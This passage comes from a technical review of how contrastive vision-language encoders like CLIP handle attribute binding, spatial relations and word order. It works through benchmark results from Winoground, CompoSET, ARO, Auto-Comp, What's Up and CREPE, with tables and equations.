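| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | 67.00 |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | 60.00 |
| Chance | 16.67 | 50.00 |

GPT-4.1 is a multimodal language model from OpenAI, and Zhu and colleagues derived its scores from the probability it gives to an answer. They describe 91.38% as the first result above the human level of 85.5%. The comparison is uneven because 91.38% is a matching score and the human figure is a group score. Any item that counts as correct under the group score also counts under the matching score, so people would get a matching score of at least 85.5%, and probably more.

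CLIP-B16's matching score is above chance, even though its group score is only 7.25%. It matched 240 of the 400 items correctly, 40 more than expected from guessing and about four times the standard error of 10. The 30 non-compositional items can account for at most 15 of the extra 40. CLIP-B16's scores therefore carry some information about the arrangement, or about something correlated with it.

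That "something" could be simple. The specialists chose each photograph separately, so the two pictures in an item usually differ in many ways. If people tend to name the more prominent object first, and the text encoder gives more weight to early words, D could be positive without the encoder representing which object is inside the other. Winoground can't exclude this possibility, whichever scoring rule is used.

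Zhu and colleagues also train the model on its own answers. Their algorithm, Test-Time Matching, treats the assignments with the largest margins as correct labels, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats this with a lower threshold each time. This raised CLIP-B16 from 60.00% to 65.44% and SigLIP-B16 from 67.00% to 72.50% without human labels. They also point out that fitting a model to a correct assignment makes that assignment pass under the original group score, so they regard the ability as hidden rather than absent.

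A classifier with one description can't use the matching score. To compute D, it would need a second caption and a second image, and would have to know that each caption belongs to exactly one of the images. It has only u · v for each image, which includes the general preference for certain images that D cancels out. In the mug example, the joint assignment is correct, but the classifier built on the second caption chooses the wrong photograph. Zhu and colleagues also matched all of Winoground's images to all its captions at once, without telling the algorithm which ones form an item. SigLIP-B16 then got 44.38% right, or 46.78% after self-training. This method still requires every image to have its own caption in the set, whereas a classifier may receive a hundred images in a row that don't fit its description.

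### One change in one scene

CompoSET removes incidental differences between the two pictures in each item. Delisle and Perona had a model generate 80 detailed scenes and make 2,287 edited versions of them, changing one thing in each, such as the colour of a tin. One of the two researchers checked every edited picture and discarded 511, which left 1,776 items, or about 22 per scene. On average, about 8% of the pixels differ between the two pictures in an item, compared with about 97% in Winoground. The scenes are also more crowded, with around 21 detectable objects each, compared with 5 in Winoground.

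The scoring follows Winoground. All 22 contrastive encoders had group scores below the chance level of 16.7%. The best, a large version of SigLIP 2, reached 13.9%, and CLIP ViT-B/32 reached 4.4%. Every encoder's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below chance, even after accounting for the many items that share a scene. The large SigLIP 2 had scored 49.5% on BiVLC, an earlier test with the same chance level but separately generated images. Delisle and Perona conclude that much of the apparent progress on earlier tests is an artefact of how those tests were designed.

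The averages hide large differences between the kinds of edit. The table gives group scores for 14 representative encoders. The last three columns are averages over all 14 for short, medium and long captions.

| What changes | Items | CLIP ViT-B/32 (%) | Best encoder (%) | Short (%) | Medium (%) | Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 206 | 20.4 | 52.4 | 35.3 | 34.7 | 30.5 |
| Action | 101 | 7.9 | 48.8 | 27.2 | 27.3 | 23.4 |
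| Kind of object | 101 | 5.9 | 29.7 | 15.3 | 15.7 | 14.9 |
| Pattern | 101 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 16.1 | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Material | 161 | 1.7 | 16.4 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Shape | 103 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 11.5 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
| Pose | 104 | 3.8 | 14.1 | 10.4 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Number of objects | 100 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| State of an object | 146 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Presence of an object | 104 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
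| Transparency | 100 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Position | 99 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Two colours swapped | 104 | 2.2 | 18.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Two materials swapped | 101 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Two positions swapped | 100 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Two roles swapped | 45 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The clearest evidence about binding comes from comparing the first row with the one for swapped colours, since both edits change colours in the same collection of scenes. The encoders can often tell when a new colour replaces an old one, because the caption names a colour that has appeared or disappeared. Nearly all of them fail when two objects exchange colours, which leaves both colours present in both pictures. The exception is DreamLIP, which was trained on detailed captions written by a model and scored 18.6%, slightly above chance.

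Bag-of-words behaviour doesn't explain the whole table. Captions that differ in transparency, state or number contain different words, but the scores are still near zero. The encoder may be missing the visual detail or the meaning of the word in these cases. The presence score may partly reflect a problem with negation, since many of those captions mention the missing object after "but no".

Longer captions generally lower the scores. The short captions have a median of 4 tokens and name only the object and the edited property, while the long ones have a median of 25 and also describe the surroundings. The edited phrase is the same in both, and all the captions fit within CLIP's 77-token limit. The large SigLIP 2 drops from 14.6% on short captions to 12.4% on long ones, while DreamLIP scores about the same on both, with 13.1% on short and 13.7% on long. Accurate but irrelevant details may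 therefore make a classifier's description less effective.

The very low scores on swaps don't imply that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment. Delisle and Perona infer this preference because they expect a bag-of-words reader to score at chance. But for a pure bag-of-words reader, v₁ − v₂ is zero, so by the inequalities above all the comparisons are ties and the group score is 0%, not 16.7%. An encoder with a tiny D of random sign would also score close to zero, since almost any preference for one image or one caption would outweigh it. For example, in their own analysis of an older test, What's Up, CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right one of two images for a given preposition 52.1% of the time, about what guessing gives, but its image score was only 5.6%. The matching score would show whether the encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment on CompoSET, because such a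 preference would push it well below 50%.

The same inequalities suggest why choosing the image is harder on Winoground, while choosing the caption is harder on CompoSET. Winoground's captions share their words, so v₁ − v₂ is likely to be short, while its images differ a great deal. This makes D small compared with the preference for one image, which lowers the image score. CompoSET's images are nearly identical, so u₁ − u₂ is short and D is small compared with the preference for one caption, which lowers the text score. All 22 encoders did better on CompoSET at choosing the image than at choosing the caption, but the best of them passed the image score on only 29.6% of the items, just above the 25% expected by chance.

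The findings of *Test-Time Matching* and *CompoSET* are therefore compatible. The encoders' scores contain some information about how the parts of a scene fit together, or about features that accompany that arrangement in ordinary photographs, and comparing the scores jointly can reveal it. In a carefully matched pair of pictures, that information is usually too weak to outweigh the encoder's other biases, and a classifier with one description cannot cancel those biases.

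A score for a kind of edit is also a poor guide to how an encoder handles a particular description. Across CompoSET's items, the kind of edit explains only 3.7% of the variation in the margins, while the combination of edit and scene explains another 16%. The same change of colour may be easy for an encoder in one scene and impossible in another, so anyone who relies on a description has to test it on the kind of images the classifier will receive.

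## Which attribute belongs to which object

In CompoSET, contrastive encoders often detected when a new colour replaced an old one, but nearly all failed to detect when two objects exchanged colours. Other tests of such swaps show how the failure depends on the encoder and the number of objects. These tests can't show whether the encoder fails to encode which colour goes with which object or encodes it in a form that cosine similarity doesn't capture, so researchers have also examined the image and text vectors separately.

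### Choosing between a caption and its swap

ARO's attribute test, Visual Genome Attribution, uses photographs from Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 images with labelled objects, attributes and relations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose photographs with two fairly large objects, cropped each photograph to the smallest rectangle containing both objects, and paired the crop with a true caption such as "the crouched cat and the open door". The false caption swaps the attributes to give "the open cat and the crouched door". The test has 28,748 cases covering 117 pairs of attributes. CLIP chose the true caption in about 62% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

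The test has so many cases that the extra 12 points can't be luck. But they may not come from binding either, because the true caption is often more plausible than the false one. For example, a crouching cat is more plausible than a crouching door. GPT-2, which had no access to the pictures, did better on this test than the encoders. Plausibility may also have helped the other three models in the ARO paper, Flava (73%), X-VLM (87%) and BLIP (88%).

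Artificial shapes avoid this problem, since a cube is as likely to be red as yellow. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours and had CLIP choose among five labels, each naming a single object. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere, the correct label might be "red cube", and the four false ones would be "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two random labels such as "blue sphere" and "red cylinder".

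With one object in the picture, CLIP was right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the data subset. With two objects, it scored 27%, 7% and 31% on the three subsets. An encoder that recognized every colour and shape but not which colour belonged to which shape could rule out the two random labels and guess among the other three, scoring about 33%. The 7% comes from a subset with only two coloured shapes, a brown cube and a green cylinder. If every picture there shows both, a fixed preference for one wrong label, such as "green cube", could make nearly every answer wrong.

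The problem therefore affects even descriptions that name only one object, as it did in the toy interpreter. "A red cube" works well if each picture contains one object, but if a picture contains a second object, CLIP can no longer reliably tell whether the cube is the red one.

### From two objects to three

In *Auto-Comp*, Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026) tested 20 contrastive encoders on realistic pictures of everyday objects. Their pipeline combines 250 kinds of object with 20 colours, draws each combination with an image generator, and discards pictures in which other models find a wrong object or colour. The encoder then chooses among captions covering every way of assigning the colours to the objects, which gives two captions for two objects and six for three.

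| On a white background | Two objects (%) | Three objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 57.3 | 13.9 |
| Best encoder trained with CLIP's loss | 70.6 | 17.2 |
| Best encoder trained with SigLIP's loss | 74.0 | 19.2 |
| Three generative models | 88.3–90.3 | 82.5–89.8 |
| People | 97.5 | 97.0 |

A different encoder was best in each column, so no single model reached both 74.0% and 19.2%. Generative models, which answer in words, did much better on the same pictures, although one of them, Gemma 3, had also helped choose which pictures to keep.

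Having more captions to choose from explains only part of the drop. If the six caption scores varied independently, with normal distributions of equal spread, and the true caption beat any one rival 74% of the time, it would come first about 42% of the time. That is more than twice the best observed score. Two of the strongest encoders identified the colour of a lone object in 90.2% and 91.7% of cases, so recognition isn't the obstacle either. A language model that saw only the captions scored 51.2% with two objects and 17.4% with three, so the wording doesn't reveal the answer.

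Sbrolli and colleagues suspect that the encoders have learned a heuristic for two objects that doesn't extend to three. The heuristic may rely on prominence. If the image generator tends to draw the first object in its prompt larger, and the encoder gives more weight to early words, the colour named first will usually match the colour that dominates the picture. The true caption would then win more often than its swap, even if the encoder doesn't bind colours to objects. *Auto-Comp* doesn't test this explanation.

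A harder version of the test, the Confusion benchmark, also allows colours and objects to repeat, as in "a red cube and a red sphere". Two objects give 16 captions, so chance is 6.3%, and the best encoder scored 54.3%. The toy interpreter would easily reject the repeated colour, giving that caption 0.82 and the true one 1.0, but real encoders often don't. On average, 47% of their errors were plain colour swaps, and most of the rest involved repetition.

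The encoders' scores may be too low, because the false captions, as Sbrolli and colleagues define them, include "a blue sphere and a red cube", which is true of a picture with a red cube and a blue sphere. However, people scored 97.5% on the Confusion benchmark, which would be hard if two of the options were correct, so the version they took may leave that caption out.

The largest SigLIP 2 also scored lower when the same coloured objects appeared in a realistic scene with a more natural caption, falling from 72.1% to 69.0% on swaps and from 52.3% to 41.8% on the Confusion benchmark. Sbrolli and colleagues attribute this mainly to the other colours and objects in the image. Tests on a white background may therefore overstate how well an encoder assigns colours to objects in ordinary photographs.

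### Recovering a colour from one vector

All these tests compare an image vector with a text vector. A failure could mean that one of the vectors lacks the attribute-object pairing, or that both contain it and the comparison doesn't detect it. Koishigarina and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities with linear probes on CLIP's frozen vectors.

They used scenes with two objects and trained one probe for each kind of object. The probe for cubes takes a vector x, from an image or a caption, and predicts the cube's colour:

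$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{k}\,(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$$

Here k runs over the possible colours, and training sets the weights w_k and offsets b_k. On CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with simple shapes in eight colours, chance accuracy is 12.5%. The probes were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for captions.

Koishigarina and colleagues got similar results on pictures of animals with varying attributes. In an existing dataset of such pictures, the attribute depended on whether the animal was on the left or the right, so a probe could have used position as a shortcut. They made a new version, PUG:SPARE, that removed this link, and the probes still scored 95% on images and 100% on captions.

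The artificial bag-of-words encoder gives a stricter baseline than chance, since probes still reached 85% accuracy on its text vectors and 66% on its image vectors. Probes on CLIP's vectors scored 15 points higher for captions and 30 points higher for images. In more crowded scenes, accuracy stayed above 80% for captions but fell for images, from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

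Koishigarina and colleagues also borrowed a task called conjunctive search from research on visual attention. The task is to tell whether a picture of many green spheres and red cubes also contains a red sphere. The red sphere adds no new colour or shape, so a list of the concepts in the picture is the same with or without it. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors found the odd object with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. Comparing the same image vectors with captions gave only chance accuracy.

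With two objects, too, the probes can recover which colour belongs to which object from either the image vector or the text vector alone, but the cosine similarity between the two vectors carries almost no information about the pairing. When CLIP used cosine similarity to choose between a caption and a version with the colours swapped, it scored 58% on CLEVR and 50% on PUG:SPARE.

### Why the cosine can miss it

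This is possible if the two encoders store the pairing in different directions. Let x = 1 for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, and x = −1 for a picture with the colours exchanged. Let y be the same for captions. Ignoring the final scaling to length one, suppose the vectors are

$$u = u_0 + \beta x\,q, \qquad v = v_0 + \alpha y\,p$$

The vectors u₀ and v₀ hold everything that stays the same when the colours are exchanged. The unit vectors q and p are the directions in which the image and text encoders record the pairing, and β and α are the strengths of that record. A linear probe can recover x from u and y from v. But the swap margin is

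$$M = 2\alpha x\,(u_0 \cdot p) + 2\alpha\beta\,(q \cdot p)$$

The term with u₀ changes sign between the two pictures, so it favours the right caption for one and the wrong caption for the other. Only the term with q · p helps for both pictures, and it is zero if q and p are at right angles. In that case the interpreter can't use the pairing, even though both vectors contain it.

Koishigarina and colleagues found evidence for such a mismatch in the probes' weights. On CLEVR, the weights of the image probes and the text probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.20. If misaligned directions are the problem, a matrix that turns the text vectors should help. Their method, LABCLIP, replaces the score u · v with

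$$s = u \cdot A v$$

The matrix A starts as the identity, which changes nothing. Training then adjusts it with a contrastive loss that includes a false caption for every true one, with the attributes exchanged or, for ordinary photographs, the nouns and adjectives shuffled. Both encoders stay frozen. After training, the cosine similarity between the image and text probes' weights on CLEVR rose to 0.75, and the choice between captions improved:

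| Choosing the true caption | Chance (%) | CLIP (%) | LABCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 50 | 58 | 95 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 50 | 94 |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 50 | 62 | 74 |
| Visual Genome Attribution | 50 | 63 | 69 |

For the first two rows, training and test used the same type of artificial scene. The larger gains there are strong evidence that the frozen vectors contain the pairing, because A receives only the caption and either arrangement of the colours may be the true one. For the last two rows, Koishigarina and colleagues trained A on COCO photographs, and the gains are much smaller. SugarCrepe also draws on COCO, and when they trained A on a different collection of web images, the score on SugarCrepe's swaps rose only to 68%.

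As with encoders retrained on scrambled captions, part of the gain on photographs could come from learning to reject implausible wording. Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained the encoders on similar false captions to make NegCLIP, which scored 75% on SugarCrepe's swaps and 71% on Visual Genome Attribution, hardly better than the matrix alone. LABCLIP also did slightly worse than CLIP at classifying pictures of single objects.

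### Results that seem to contradict the probes

Kamath and colleagues' caption reconstructions seem to support the opposite conclusion about text vectors. Their language model could not exactly reconstruct most captions from their CLIP text vectors, whereas Koishigarina's probes recovered a colour from such a vector essentially every time.

The two results are compatible because the tasks are very different. A probe picks one of eight colours for a known object, while a reconstruction has to get every word right and can fail even if the vector records which object has which colour.

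Anudeep and Poddar (2026) raise a more direct objection in *Where Compositionality Hides*. They trained a small neural network to decide whether an image and a caption match, using CLIP's image and text vectors joined end to end as input. It scored 50.0% on SugarCrepe's swapped objects and 51.5% on its swapped attributes, where guessing gives 50%. They conclude that fixing wrong caption choices requires more than these two vectors.

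But the network also scored 50.0% on captions in which a new attribute replaces the true one. CLIP's cosine similarity scores 80% across SugarCrepe's replaced objects, attributes and relations, and 62% on swaps. The network therefore failed to learn something that a dot product of the same two vectors already provides. This failure probably reflects the training more than the vectors, because the network had at most 3,000 image–caption pairs from which to learn to multiply the entries of one vector by those of the other.

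| Experiment | Vectors used | Task | Accuracy (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koishigarina and colleagues, probe | Image only | Name an object's colour | 96 | 12.5 |
| Koishigarina and colleagues, probe | Text only | Name an object's colour | 100 | 12.5 |
| Anudeep and Poddar, network | Image and text | Judge match or mismatch on swaps | 50.0–51.5 | 50 |
| CLIP's cosine on CLEVR | Image and text | Choose caption over swap | 58 | 50 |
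| LABCLIP on CLEVR | Image and text | Choose caption over swap | 95 | 50 |

Anudeep and Poddar's conclusion that the two vectors are not enough conflicts with LABCLIP, which uses only those vectors. LABCLIP has the better evidence, because recovering the information proves that it is there, while a failure to recover it may only mean that the method is poor. It is less clear how far such a matrix generalizes. Anudeep and Poddar trained a scorer of the same mathematical form on ColorSwap, a set of 300 items with exchanged colours, and tested it on Winoground, where the group score improved by at most 0.75 points. ColorSwap is a small training set and Winoground involves much more than colours, but the result gives little reason to expect one matrix to work for every kind of swap.

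Unlike Koishigarina and colleagues, Lewis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's image vectors behave like a "bag of concepts", partly because training didn't help with new combinations. After they fine-tuned CLIP on 14 combinations of colour and shape, it chose the right label for 87% of the two-object training pictures. On eight combinations absent from training, it scored 0.25%, while guessing would score about 20%. A bias towards familiar labels probably explains this low score. For instance, red cubes and yellow cylinders were both new, but swapping their colours gives "yellow cube" and "red cylinder", which had both been correct answers in training.

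Another of their systems supports the probe results. It left CLIP's image vectors frozen and represented each noun as a vector and each adjective as a matrix that multiplies the noun's vector. On the training combinations, it chose the right label for 99.4% of 20,000 two-object pictures. It compared each picture with the vectors of only 14 correct labels and their false alternatives, so it could hardly have memorized the pictures. The frozen image vectors must therefore distinguish a red cube beside a yellow sphere from a yellow cube beside a red sphere. On new combinations, however, the system scored only 0.08%.

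Koishigarina and colleagues explain the difference by noting that Lewis and colleagues also tested generalization to new combinations. The probes Koishigarina and colleagues used faced an easier version of that problem. A probe can't learn to answer "red" for cubes unless it has seen red cubes, so the test scenes must have paired familiar coloured objects in new ways. The probes show that CLIP encodes a red cube differently from a blue one and that a linear classifier can learn this difference from examples, but not that the encoding of a red cube can be predicted from those of other red things and other cubes.

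*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. It finds that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of its objects' vectors, which is why probes on one kind of vector succeed. However, the function that turns a colour and a shape into an object's vector is highly complex in CLIP. If "red" and "cube" don't combine simply and regularly, we can't expect a system that has learned 14 combinations to get the fifteenth right.

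### What the classifier can use

A probe would be of little use in a text-bottleneck classifier, because after training on the example images, its fitted weights would determine the predictions instead of the sentence. LABCLIP preserves the bottleneck because its matrix is fixed before the classifier receives any examples and the new concept still enters only through a sentence. With the standard score u · v, however, the interpreter uses the pairing of attributes with objects only to the extent that the image and text vectors express it in the same direction.

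Even that part has to compete with what the image and caption share. Anudeep and Poddar call this shared-content interference. For a caption v₁ and its swap v₂, they write

$$\bar v = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_1 + v_2), \qquad \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_1 - v_2)$$

so that the score of the first caption is u · v̄ + u · δ. The part u · v̄ measures how well the image fits the content that both captions have in common, such as a cube, a sphere, red and blue. It can be much higher for one picture than for another, whichever way round the colours are. The part u · δ carries the preference for one arrangement.

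Because both captions have length one, v̄ and δ are at right angles. Anudeep and Poddar could therefore remove the component of each image vector along v̄ without changing which caption scores higher for the image. After this correction, every item that passes the text score also passes the group score. On ColorSwap, the group score rose from 12.0% to 35.7% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 37.0% to 67.3% for the best encoder, a version of SigLIP. In the remaining failures, the wrong caption scores higher for an image, which the correction can't change.

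The correction needs both captions. When Anudeep and Poddar removed the average of an unrelated caption pair, CLIP's group score on Winoground fell from 9.0% to 7.0%. A classifier with one description normally has no second caption, but for simple colour descriptions its builder could write one by swapping the colours, then reject images that score higher with the swapped caption. On *Auto-Comp*'s two-object pictures, this check would keep only about 57% of the images that fit the description with CLIP ViT-B/16, and 74% with the best encoder.

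Making better use of the encoders' internal outputs may help more. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) match regions of the image with segments of the caption and report dramatic improvements without retraining the encoders. They suggest that the weakness may come less from what the encoders represent than from scoring with one global cosine. Their method uses more detailed information than the two final vectors contain, so its success is separate evidence from LABCLIP's.

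LABCLIP's results come from choosing captions for a given image. A classifier with a single description must instead rank different images against one caption, and the results don't show how well LABCLIP does this. Transforming the text vectors can strengthen the signal for which attribute belongs to which object, but it doesn't guarantee that every picture with a red cube and a blue sphere will score above every picture with the colours swapped.

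## Relations, word order and longer descriptions

A relation has a kind and a direction. In "the horse is eating the grass", the kind is eating and the direction is from the horse to the grass. Changing the kind means changing a word, such as "on" to "under", while reversing the direction only reorders the words. An encoder could therefore distinguish every relation word and still not register which object does what to which. Researchers have also scrambled whole captions to test sensitivity to word order in general. An encoder can pass a test of kind, direction or general word order and fail another, although people often treat all three as one weakness.

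### Which way a relation runs

ARO's Visual Genome Relation test measures whether a model can tell which way a relation runs between two objects. It has 23,937 cases covering 48 relations. Each case pairs a true caption, such as "the dog is behind the tree", with a version that swaps the two objects, so random guessing scores 50%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report averages that weight every relation equally. CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. BLIP, which did far better than CLIP on attributes, scored 66% and 56%. For a picture of a horse eating grass, BLIP gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

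CLIP's 61% on verbs may partly reflect how plausible the captions are, since GPT-2 beat the encoders on this test without any images. Flava's 25% on relations is odder, because a model that ignored word order would score near 50%. To fall that far below 50%, Flava must consistently score the false caption higher than the true one.

The toy interpreter shows one way this could happen. Suppose the second object in a caption has a weight of 0.8, the less prominent object in a picture also has a weight of 0.8, and "behind" adds nothing. In a picture of a dog behind a tree, the tree is more prominent. The true caption names the dog first and scores 0.976, while "the tree is behind the dog" scores 1.0. With "in front of", the same bias would favour the true caption. It is not known whether Flava has this bias. However, a score far from 50% in either direction doesn't prove that a model reads the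 relation.

Newer training hasn't removed the problem. *CoRe* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained five models from scratch on 12 million web images, using both the original text and captions written by another model. Some of the five also learned to generate images from text and text from images, which was meant to make them retain detail. All five scored between 47.8% and 49.3% on Visual Genome Relation. One had not been trained to match images with captions and could hardly do so, yet it scored 49.2%, about the same as the others. On ARO's attribute test, by contrast, the four trained to match scored 63.6% to 66.5%, and the fifth scored 50.6%.

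The main CoRe model retained the wording of the captions. Its text representation keeps a vector for every token, and its decoder used these to reconstruct captions so closely that the exact original ranked first among 25,000 candidates in 95% of cases. But the match score compares one pooled vector per caption with one per image, and it didn't reflect the direction of the relation.

### Which relation it is

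*What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) tests whether models can distinguish spatial relations, using 820 photographs of household objects in 205 sets of four. In about half of the sets, the four photographs show an object on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table or chair. In the rest, they show an object in front of, behind, to the left of and to the right of another object on a black tabletop. The researchers used a tripod to keep everything else nearly constant within a set. Some arrangements are seldom photographed, such as a mug under a table or a dog on one. For each photograph, the model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition.

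Kamath and colleagues also built two larger tests, COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial, from existing photo collections. In both, the model chooses between two opposite captions, such as "left" and "right". They tested 18 models.

| | What's Up (%) | COCO-spatial (%) | GQA-spatial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 47.3 |
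| NegCLIP | 34.4 | 46.9 | 46.0 |
| Best model in each column | 47.8 | 71.0 | 68.1 |
| People | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

CLIP scored 31.0%. An encoder that always recognized "on" but no other preposition would do better, scoring 50% on the photographs with tables and chairs and about 37% overall. Some models gave the same one or two prepositions for every picture.

Although NegCLIP was retrained on rearranged captions, it did barely better than plain CLIP on What's Up and slightly worse on the other two tests. Training an encoder to distinguish word orders evidently doesn't enable it to recognize spatial relations such as "left" in images.

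An encoder can fail the direction test because it ignores word order or because it can't tell "left" from "right". If a lamp stands to the left of a sofa, an encoder with the second problem can't reject "the lamp is to the right of the sofa". It also can't reject "the sofa is to the left of the lamp", even if it registers word order well. CLIP's 56% on spatial relations is therefore poor evidence of bag-of-words behaviour in particular. Verbs give clearer evidence because contrastive encoders recognize actions better, and in CompoSET these encoders still failed when two participants exchanged roles.

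Kamath and colleagues also looked for prepositions in the image vectors alone. If "on" had a consistent effect on the vector, then subtracting the vector of a mug under a table from that of a mug on a table would give a difference that also works for other objects. Adding it to the vector of a bowl under a table should land close to that of the bowl on the table:

$$u_{\text{mug on}} - u_{\text{mug under}} + u_{\text{bowl under}} \approx u_{\text{bowl on}}$$

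They tried 7,200 such combinations and checked whether the right bowl picture was the nearest of the four. It was in only 9% of cases, averaged over four CLIP-type encoders, when chance would give 25%. The score is probably this low because the sum stays closest to its starting point, the bowl under the table. The same calculation with colours, using edited pictures of a red mug, a yellow mug and so on, succeeded in 61% of cases. Changing an object's colour therefore shifts CLIP's image vector in a similar way for different objects, while changing its position relative to another object mostly doesn't. The vector may still record position in a less regular form, but then a caption containing "on" would have no common direction to match.

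Using a more common phrase doesn't help much either. Kamath and colleagues replaced "behind" with "in the background", which is more frequent in web captions, and saw no dramatic improvement.

### Sensitivity to order in general

ARO's order tests, where chance is 20%, scramble each caption in four ways. For "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair", the results are:

| What changes places | Result |
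|---|---|
| Nouns and adjectives | green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene |
| All other words | remarkable scene behind a blue ball with a green chair |
| Groups of three words | a green chair remarkable scene with a blue ball behind |
| Words within each group of three | scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair |

CLIP picks the true caption in about 48% of cases on COCO and 60% on Flickr30k, both well above chance, so it is at least somewhat sensitive to word order. The six encoders that Vo and colleagues tested had a lower average score, but it was also above chance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that models have "little to no preference toward correctly formed sentences", a description that fits BLIP and Flava better than CLIP.

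An answer counts as correct only if CLIP scores the true caption above all four scrambles, so on Flickr30k the caption outranks each type of scramble in at least 60% of cases, including the type that moves only nouns and adjectives. On COCO, an encoder that always rejected three of the scrambles but couldn't distinguish the fourth from the original would score 50%, so CLIP's 48% is compatible with detecting broken phrases but missing a grammatical swap of "blue" and "green".

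Neither figure shows that CLIP reads relations. Most scrambled captions are nonsense, so a text-only model can reject them without seeing the image, and the tests inflate the scores of any model that has learned what fluent text looks like. Both figures are consistent with the models' success at matching shuffled captions to pictures, because a model can score the intact caption slightly higher and still rank the same picture first.

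### Combinations absent from training

All these tests use short captions and mostly familiar pairings. In *CREPE*, Ma, Hong and colleagues (2022) tested encoders on combinations absent from their training captions and on longer captions. They call the ability to handle new combinations systematicity, and the ability to handle increasingly complex expressions productivity.

Ma and colleagues call a single object, attribute or relation an atom. A compound joins atoms, either an attribute with an object ("black dog") or two objects through a relation ("man hugs child"). To test systematicity, they used a parser to list every atom and compound in the training captions of three public image–text collections. They then sorted test captions from Visual Genome into three groups. In the first, every compound appeared in the training captions. In the second, every atom appeared but at least one compound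 did not. The third contained captions with new atoms, but it had too few usable false captions.

There are two kinds of false caption. The first replaces an atom with an opposite or related word, so "a grill on top of the porch" becomes "a grill underneath the porch". The candidate words came from a dictionary of word meanings, and a language model picked the most sensible one. The second kind splits a compound's atoms between two wrong compounds, so "a pink car" becomes "a blue car and a pink toy". The scores below are the percentages of images for which the true caption ranked first.

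| Encoder and training data | Atom replaced, seen compounds | Atom replaced, unseen compounds | Compound split, seen compounds | Compound split, unseen compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20.0 | 20.0 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| ResNet-50, CC-12M | 39.3 | 34.9 | 48.0 | 45.3 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 55.3 | 42.8 | 52.3 | 54.8 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 59.1 | 47.9 | 57.1 | 60.8 |

With replaced atoms, accuracy on unseen compounds falls by 4 to 13 points, and it falls most for the encoders trained on LAION-400M, the largest collection. With split compounds, accuracy hardly changes. Ma and colleagues suspect that these false captions are easier because they are longer and contain more mistakes. The toy interpreter's scores are consistent with this. For a picture of a pink car, it gives "a pink car" 1.0 and "a blue car and a pink toy" 0.71, because blue and toy are missing from the picture. A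 bag-of-words reader can therefore reject the split captions, even though they were meant to expose encoders that don't bind.

Novelty may not be the only cause of the fall on replaced atoms. In the examples Ma and colleagues examined for the LAION-trained encoders, the familiar captions were mostly two-atom phrases like "purple couch", while the unfamiliar ones more often contained relations, like "curtains on the window". One encoder scored "plants on bob and plants off building" higher than "plants on a building". Part of the fall may therefore come from the trouble with prepositions. The sorting into seen and unseen was also imperfect, since the parser found only 40% of the compounds that join two objects in a sample of LAION captions. Some "unseen" compounds must have occurred in training, which would make the measured drop too small.

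### Longer captions

To test productivity, Ma and colleagues started from Visual Genome's scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture with their attributes and relations (together called atoms). They used random walks through these graphs to collect sets of 4 to 12 connected atoms. They wrote captions for the smallest sets with a template and for the rest with GPT-3, and cropped each picture around the objects its caption named.

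The encoder then had to pick each true caption out from five false ones of a single type, so chance was 16.7%. There were three types of false caption: one with an atom replaced, one with two or more atoms of the same sort swapped, and one with a negation added. The table gives scores for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 on the replaced and swapped types. The last column gives the percentage of captions for which an encoder of the same design, trained on LAION-400M, found the right image among 1,508.

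| Atoms in caption | Atom replaced (%) | Atoms swapped (%) | Images in swap test | Right image found among 1,508 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.7 | 25.9 | 27 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 36 | 18.7 |
| 6 | 21.3 | 22.9 | 262 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 19.8 | 15.6 | 505 | 23.5 |
| 8 | 18.6 | 15.1 | 991 | 26.2 |
| 9 | 18.1 | 16.6 | 884 | 26.1 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 1,293 | 27.4 |
| 11 | 18.1 | 20.9 | 1,076 | 28.8 |
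| 12 | 16.7 | 19.0 | 1,578 | 32.2 |

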